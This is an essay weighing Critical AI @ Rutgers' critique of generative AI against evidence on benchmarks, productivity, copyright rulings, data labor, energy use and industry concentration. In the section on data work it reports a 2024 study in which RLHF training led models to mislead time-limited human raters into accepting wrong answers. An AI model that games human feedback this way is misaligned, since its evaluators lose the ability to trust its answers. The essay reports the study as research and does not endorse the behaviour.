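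Companies also promise knowledge without effort. The Baffler observes that "friction" has become a pejorative in the technology industry for something designers should remove. The Rutgers group wants students to think about what they lose when it is gone. Comparing six search results and deciding which to trust gives a student practice at judging sources, which reading one finished paragraph does not. The objection is sound for anyone trying to learn a subject, but it has little force for someone converting ounces to grams.

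Critics have complained about AI hype for decades. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who complained in 1972 about daily reports that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognize patterns, and would soon take people's jobs. Dreyfus was right about the machines of 1972, but computers now do the first three very well. Because a claim can be hype when a company makes it and true later, critics have to keep rechecking the claims they dispute.

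### Selling chatbots to schools

Critical AI @ Rutgers thinks AI investors need schools because businesses have been slow to show a return on the technology. If companies can present a chatbot as a "copilot" for students, schools can give the industry customers and respectability. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), Bender describes colleges inundated with claims that prompt engineering is an essential skill.

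The group answers that writing a good prompt may require knowledge and control over writing, which students get by writing. Vendors treat an essay as a product to be made faster, while teachers see it mostly as a by-product of reading, drafting and revising. In *Critical AI Literacy*, a set of slides for a library webinar, Goodlad (2023) had already predicted that students would find good uses for some chatbots, but not in college writing.

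Such promises have a poor record in education. Education Next's *Generative AI in Education* (2024) cites Thomas Edison's 1913 prediction that films would make schoolbooks obsolete within a decade, along with Bill Gates's April 2023 forecast of what generative AI would do within 18 months. This record is a reason to ask for evidence before buying, though it can't show that the next product will fail. The paper also cites a survey in which only 6% of American public school teachers thought AI tools did more good than harm, but the survey recorded teachers' opinions and did not directly measure how much students learn.

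*Refusing Educational Technology* (Shah, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimism is the default position in education, even among people who worry that technology worsens inequity, and that few people regard refusing it as legitimate. Academic critics are less isolated than that suggests, since the journal editorial *Critiquing AI in Education* dismisses "Critique of AI is growing" as too predictable an opening line. The Rutgers group itself does not advocate refusal and wants teachers to decide according to their learning goals.

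The argument about jobs has become harder to dismiss since the group wrote its fall 2025 guide, at least in programming, where some employers now insist on AI. But a graduate who can't tell good code from bad won't be much help checking a model's code, so employers' demand for AI doesn't determine when students should start using it.

### What the models could do by November 2026

In an August 2026 interview, Goodlad stood by the 2024 issue. She also said that models "rarely can replace" the workers they supposedly can, however large the budget, and that running the models often costs considerably more than employing the workers.

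She is right to distrust version numbers, and the remedy is to give successive models the same test. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

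Eight months of progress on that scale is real. The two scores also show why a reader should ask how the models were tested. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the model with the perfect score trailed it when both were tested the same way.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing Goodlad's claim about workers. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

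As its success rate rises, a model can quickly become worth paying for. Suppose a client tries the model first, pays *a* for the attempt and *r* for someone to check it, and hires a freelancer for *H* if it fails. With a success rate of *p*, the expected cost is *a* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so trying the model saves money when *a* + *r* is less than *pH*. On a $500 project, the attempt and the check together had to cost under $12.50 at the 2025 rate of 2.5%. At 41.3%, the limit is $206.50. This assumes that the checker catches every failure and that delay costs nothing.

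"Rarely" is therefore wrong for this kind of work. But freelance projects are a favorable case for the models, because somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down, whereas an employee often has to work that out. The models also failed on more than half of the projects.

Studies of programmers show a similar gap between finishing tasks and getting results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers who know that a manager is counting their changes can split the same work into smaller ones, so the doubling may overstate the gain.

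In fall 2025 Critical AI @ Rutgers wrote that there was "no evidence" of improved productivity. That is no longer true of programming, though output has risen much less than activity. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace.

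### Revenue, losses and the word "bubble"

Goodlad calls generative AI a "trillion dollar speculative bubble". Critical AI @ Rutgers borrows a related argument from the journalist Matteo Wong, who described the industry as asking the world for "a trillion-dollar tautology". Promoters justify any amount of spending by citing AI's power to transform the world, then rely on the spending to bring about that transformation, so investors can't use this reasoning to decide when to stop.

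Customers' money comes from outside the circle. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, so it spent roughly $1.03 for each dollar of revenue. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, not the cost of running models. These figures suggest that customers are willing to pay for the product.

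They don't rule out a bubble either. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. In a bubble, investors pay more than later profits can justify, and this can happen even with something useful. In the 1840s, British investors lost fortunes on railway lines that trains went on using. If AI shares collapsed, Goodlad would have been right about the price, but the collapse wouldn't show that the models can't do the work.

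### Objections from other critics

Some of the sharpest objections to this criticism come from the left. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as "a lie of exaggeration", a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They agree that there is plenty of hype but argue that correcting it would leave the political uses of AI untouched.

One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program, which uses AI to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel over their speech. An inaccurate system will flag the wrong people, and they argue that this makes it more useful for intimidation, since nobody can be sure of being safe. A critic who reported only the error rate would miss this, and an agency could respond by buying a better model.

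They make a similar argument about wages. An executive who announces that AI will replace programmers is advertising to investors, but the announcement also threatens programmers. That threat can hold wages down even if the model does mediocre work, because employers often accept lower quality at a lower price. Goodlad's claim that AI "rarely can replace" workers doesn't address this problem, since workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs.

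But Blix and Glimmer underrate what deflating AI hype can do. A union is in a stronger position if it can show that its employer's threat is empty. Accurate information about the models matters to both sides, even when it is unwelcome to the union. Blix and Glimmer are also too confident that AI systems are "by design, incapable of not bullshitting", because hallucination rates differ widely between models.

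Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but treats the result as frightening instead of wonderful. Goodlad mostly avoids this mistake because she doubts the claims. Her group comes closer to it in a classroom exercise about a boast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that young people hardly make life decisions without asking ChatGPT, and that it has "the full context on every person in their life". The guide directs students to the surveillance implications of the boast, though they might first ask whether it is true.

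Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with Goodlad more directly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on people and organizations than on the models, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Narayanan is on the journal's masthead, yet he accepts much of what Goodlad calls hype.

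Their account fits the programming studies better than Goodlad's does. Code became much easier to produce, but releases rose far less, perhaps because people still had to review the code and decide what was worth releasing. Their account also keeps the most useful part of Goodlad's case against technodeterminism, the belief that a technology's spread is inevitable and beyond public choice. A school board that expects the models to keep improving can still decide that twelve-year-olds should write their own essays.

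## Data, labor, energy and corporate power

Goodlad and her co-authors' complaints about data, labor, energy and corporate power depend on facts about contracts, wages and power plants, not on what LLMs understand. A company whose model reasons perfectly could still owe something to the people whose writing it used. Some of the relevant facts have changed since Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised several of these concerns in 2021.

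### Training text and consent

To collect training text, companies run crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save a copy of each page. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay out by posting a file, but a crawler's operator can ignore it. Engineers then strip out duplicates and spam and add books and computer code. Critical AI @ Rutgers objects that companies gather this material without asking, crediting or paying the writers. Some publishers have since signed licensing deals, including the *New York Times* with Amazon, but most people who have posted on the web have nobody to negotiate for them.

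Consent is also hard to define. In January 2026, Klein, Martin and colleagues set out eight claims for AI researchers in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*. They point out that fan-fiction writers post on the open web but expect only their own community to read them. They praise Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, for a license that keeps its language data and model under Māori control. But they also see a drawback to leaving writing out, because scholars can't use a model to study people whose words it wasn't trained on.

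Bender, Gebru and colleagues call it "documentation debt" when a dataset is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards. Reading a dataset of fifteen trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would take one person roughly 370,000 years full-time. Critical AI @ Rutgers gives the example of LAION-5B, a dataset used for popular image generators, whose makers withdrew it in 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse images in it. Outsiders could find the images because the dataset was public, but they can't run the same check on one that a company keeps secret.

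Developers can avoid much of this debt by recording their sources as they collect them. Klein and colleagues note that the Olmo project publishes at least coarse information about its sources and filtering. Since August 2025, the European Union has also required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though a novelist can't learn from the summary whether a particular book was used.

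### Data positivism

Bode and Goodlad, who edited the "Data Worlds" issue, use the term "data positivism" for what they think is wrong with the industry's demand for text. Goodlad explains in a later essay that the term refers to the belief that having more data makes findings more certain, even when the data are incomplete or wrong.

Statisticians have a famous example. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* collected about 2.4 million straw-poll ballots and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would get 43% of the vote for president. He got 61%. The expected squared error of such an estimate is

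bias² + σ²/n,

where n is the number of responses and σ² measures how much they vary. With 2.4 million ballots, chance would typically move the result by only about 0.03 percentage points. Nearly all of the 18-point miss was bias, which came from who received the ballots and who bothered to return them. Another million ballots from the same sort of people would not have helped.

Goodlad also dismisses the industry's scaling "laws" as pseudo-scientific, and here she goes too far. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the next-word penalty L to a formula,

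L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. They estimated β at about 0.28, so doubling the text cuts the last term by about 18%. They used their results to predict that a smaller model trained on more text would beat a much larger one, then built it and found that it did. That is ordinary science. But the formula predicts how well a model will guess text like its training text, including that text's errors and omissions. An executive who extrapolates from it to human-level intelligence is making the mistake that Bode and Goodlad describe.

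Klein and colleagues suggest asking first whether a small model would do. One of their examples is an LLM that the literary scholar Ted Underwood and collaborators are training only on nineteenth-century English, so that they can run counterfactual experiments on the past. Adding text from the modern web would spoil those experiments.

### What the courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They give weight to whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

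In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on copyrighted books was fair use, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. A judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic will pay about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reported that the administrator expected to send the first payments by November 15.

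In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same month, another judge also ruled for the company, but mainly because the authors had not produced evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, both decisions were limited to the particular uses and evidence in each case, which leaves later judges a lot of room to rule differently.

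Copyright owners won the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in an AI training case, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup, to train a competing search engine on thousands of Westlaw's summaries of legal points. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The court emphasized that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in cases that do.

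The *New York Times* and other news publishers are still waiting for a New York judge to decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The US government and a venture capital firm filed briefs supporting OpenAI, but so did library associations, the American Council of the Blind and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Writers also disagree with one another. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the Ross decision a disservice to fair use, while the Copyright Alliance (2026) told the New York court that companies can already buy licenses for training, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against them.

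According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. A reader who gets the article from the chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper, while the harm from training is harder to trace to any one article.

No verdict will settle the critics' moral complaint. Fair use means use without permission, so a win for OpenAI would confirm that it did not have to ask, which is what the critics object to. A loss might get some writers paid, but the richest companies could best afford the licenses.

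### Who does the data work

Data workers write sample answers, rank a model's outputs, label images and read disturbing text to train filters that catch it. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that Kenyans working for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama read descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. OpenAI's contract paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover managers, benefits and buildings.

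Later reporting suggests this was not an isolated case. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labor rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labelers and content moderators in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, and recorded about 60 cases of psychological harm. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that Sama workers in Nairobi were labeling private video from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people undressing, which gave both the workers and the people filmed cause for complaint.

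Critical AI @ Rutgers describes the workforce as a "vast and expanding human underclass" that is usually poorly paid. This description fits the Kenyan evidence better than the newer work. In September 2025 *The Guardian* reported that contractors were paying American raters of Google's AI starting at $16 an hour, while the recruiting company Mercor said that year that its experts averaged more than $85 an hour. As models improve, companies need more doctors and programmers to write problems that the models still get wrong. These higher rates do not help workers in Nairobi, and even the American raters complained of shrinking time limits and little job security.

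Sama paid roughly as well as local alternatives, which defenders of outsourcing often say of such jobs. *TIME* put the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist at $1.52 an hour. But Sama's workers, unlike receptionists, spent nine-hour shifts reading about torture. Companies could pay for counseling, shorter shifts and better wages with a small part of what they spend on chips.

The journal has also looked at unpaid work. An article by Elizabeth Losh in the special issue on chatbots, cited by Critical AI @ Rutgers, argues that technology companies push the burden of their faulty systems onto teachers, librarians, students and parents. For example, AI companies don't pay teachers who now have to work out whether each essay came from a chatbot.

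### Does the labor make models look smarter than they are?

Critical AI @ Rutgers says that data work produces "the illusion but not the reality" of automated intelligence. This would be true of a chatbot whose answers were typed by a hidden person. Training labor is different because the raters finish their work before anyone uses the model. If the model then answers correctly, it does so without them, just as a pianist really plays even though a teacher once corrected her fingering.

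There is good evidence for a narrower version of the claim, that training on human feedback can make models look smarter than they are. People who rate answers reward what looks right to them, and they can't always tell whether it is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then asked people to judge the answers under a time limit. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task.

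The claim is much weaker when software checks the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained by having a program, rather than human raters, check its answers to mathematics and coding problems. A confident tone doesn't help a wrong answer pass such a check. The model's score on AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. People still wrote the text that the underlying model had learned from, as well as the problems and their solutions, and DeepSeek used more human examples to make its public version readable. Those people deserve credit and pay, but their work here produced a real ability.

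### Energy and water per prompt

Critical AI @ Rutgers passes on to teachers an estimate that a ChatGPT query uses, on average, ten times the energy of a search. That ratio usually comes from dividing an early estimate of about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query by Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours for a search.

It is out of date for ordinary questions. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, after a 33-fold drop in a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how the company had measured it, and Epoch AI had independently estimated about 0.3. But a median doesn't show how much energy the longest prompts use, and Google did not include images, video or training. Epoch also estimated that a question with about 75,000 words of attached text could use 40 watt-hours.

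Estimates of water use differ even more. Shaolei Ren and his colleagues calculated in 2023 that GPT-3 consumed half a liter of water for every 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 milliliters each. Google's figure was 0.26 milliliters, about five drops. Google counted only the water used in its data centers, while Ren's group also counted the water that power plants evaporate to generate the electricity. GPT-3 was also an older, less efficient model. Neither average measures the effect on a town with a shrinking aquifer, which depends on the total amount of water the nearby data center draws.

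### Total demand

Critical AI @ Rutgers also reports that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. The figure, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is sound, but it covers all data center activity, including video streaming and office email. A Greenpeace report that the group also cites attributes only about 14% of data centers' worldwide electricity consumption in 2023 to specialized AI hardware, and projects that this share will reach 47% by 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated that American data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, still a little over 4% of the country's electricity. The Berkeley researchers projected that the share would be between 6.7% and 12% in 2028.

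Chatbot questions account for little of this. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, that comes to 850 megawatt-hours a day, or 0.31 terawatt-hours a year. About 30,000 American homes use that much, and it is less than 0.2% of what the country's data centers used. But if a billion people each had an AI agent do one long task a day, at Epoch's figure of 40 watt-hours, the tasks would use 14.6 terawatt-hours a year, even though each would take less than a cent's worth of electricity. That is about as much as 1.4 million homes use, and it doesn't include training new models.

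A student saves almost no energy by skipping a chatbot question, but utilities planning for the next decade have good reason to worry about demand. Greater efficiency alone may not reduce total energy use, because people tend to do more of something as it gets cheaper. The teaching guide would be more accurate if it dropped the comparison with search and kept the projections.

### Mél Hogan and the oil fields

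Some critics think this accounting misses the main problem. Critical AI @ Rutgers quotes a 2024 essay by the media scholar Mél Hogan, who asks readers to consider how closely the AI industry works with mining and fossil fuel companies. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that efficiency accounting cannot resolve AI's harms. They also overstate data centers' energy use, saying that hyperscale data centers consume 1% to 4% of global energy supplies. The International Energy Agency put all data centers at about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, which is well under 1% of its energy.

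Changemakr's *Dangerous consequences* is more persuasive in its larger argument. It puts data centers at under 1% of global greenhouse gas emissions and argues that AI does more damage by helping companies extract oil faster and more cheaply. If software raises the output of an oil field producing 100,000 barrels a day by 1%, and burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tons of carbon dioxide, the extra oil adds around 157,000 tons a year. The year of ChatGPT prompts in the earlier calculation would cause roughly 120,000 tons on an average American grid.

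Some of the extra oil would replace oil from elsewhere, so the net effect is smaller. Oil companies also often use specialized models, not LLMs, to interpret seismic data, so this is an odd argument against chatbots. It fits better as an argument about what technology companies agree to sell. A campaign statement on the website of EPIC, an American privacy group, calls for technology companies to disclose and end their AI contracts with the oil and gas industry. This demand also exposes a weakness in Goodlad's exception for well-curated pattern-finding, since a model that finds oil may meet all her technical standards.

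### How size reinforces itself

Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, so a company needs a lot of money to start. If the model is good, revenue from customers helps pay for the next set of chips, and their conversations may become training data. Cloud companies strengthen this cycle; Microsoft, for example, invested billions in OpenAI, which spent much of the money renting Microsoft's computers.

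Goodlad quotes the antitrust writer Matthew Stoller's estimate that "between ten and twenty men" are leading the spending on infrastructure. Klein and colleagues argue that universities and even governments cannot compete, and that recent progress has come almost entirely from larger datasets, computing clusters and networks. The point about universities is hard to dispute, but the explanation of progress is too simple, because some of it came from a new method, training on checked answers, as well as from bigger budgets. Klein and colleagues also say that small improvements now cost exponentially more. That may be true for the leading companies, but everyone else can buy last year's performance for much less.

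Size also gives companies political influence, which in California was enough to weaken AI safety rules but not to prevent them. Critical AI @ Rutgers cites the lobbying against SB 1047, a 2024 state bill on the safety of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but a year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

Open-weight models are the best counterexample. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify a model whose weights have been published, so no single company controls access or price. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the cost of owning the chips. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only some months behind the leading American ones. This counts against Klein and colleagues'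 description of decisions made by "five US-based tech CEOs".

Publishing a model's weights does more to help people use it than to help them build their own. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and storing them at one byte each takes nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, which a university could afford but most households could not. A company can also stop publishing its models at any time. Critical AI @ Rutgers cites David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker's argument that Meta's Llama models do not meet the standard definition of open source. BLOOM, a model built by more than 1,000 researchers, shows that a public alternative is possible, but it never came close to displacing the commercial models.

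Openness can also make the consent problem worse. If a writer wins a lawsuit over a hosted chatbot, a court can order the company to change it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Klein and colleagues call openness "not an easy fix" because making a model freely available doesn't give its makers a right to the culture they trained it on.

People outside the industry have more say over where companies build data centers. In the United States, residents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution have blocked or delayed some projects. Their success is good evidence against technodeterminism, at least locally. Developers can still propose a project in another county, and if new sites become scarce, companies that already own large ones may gain an advantage.
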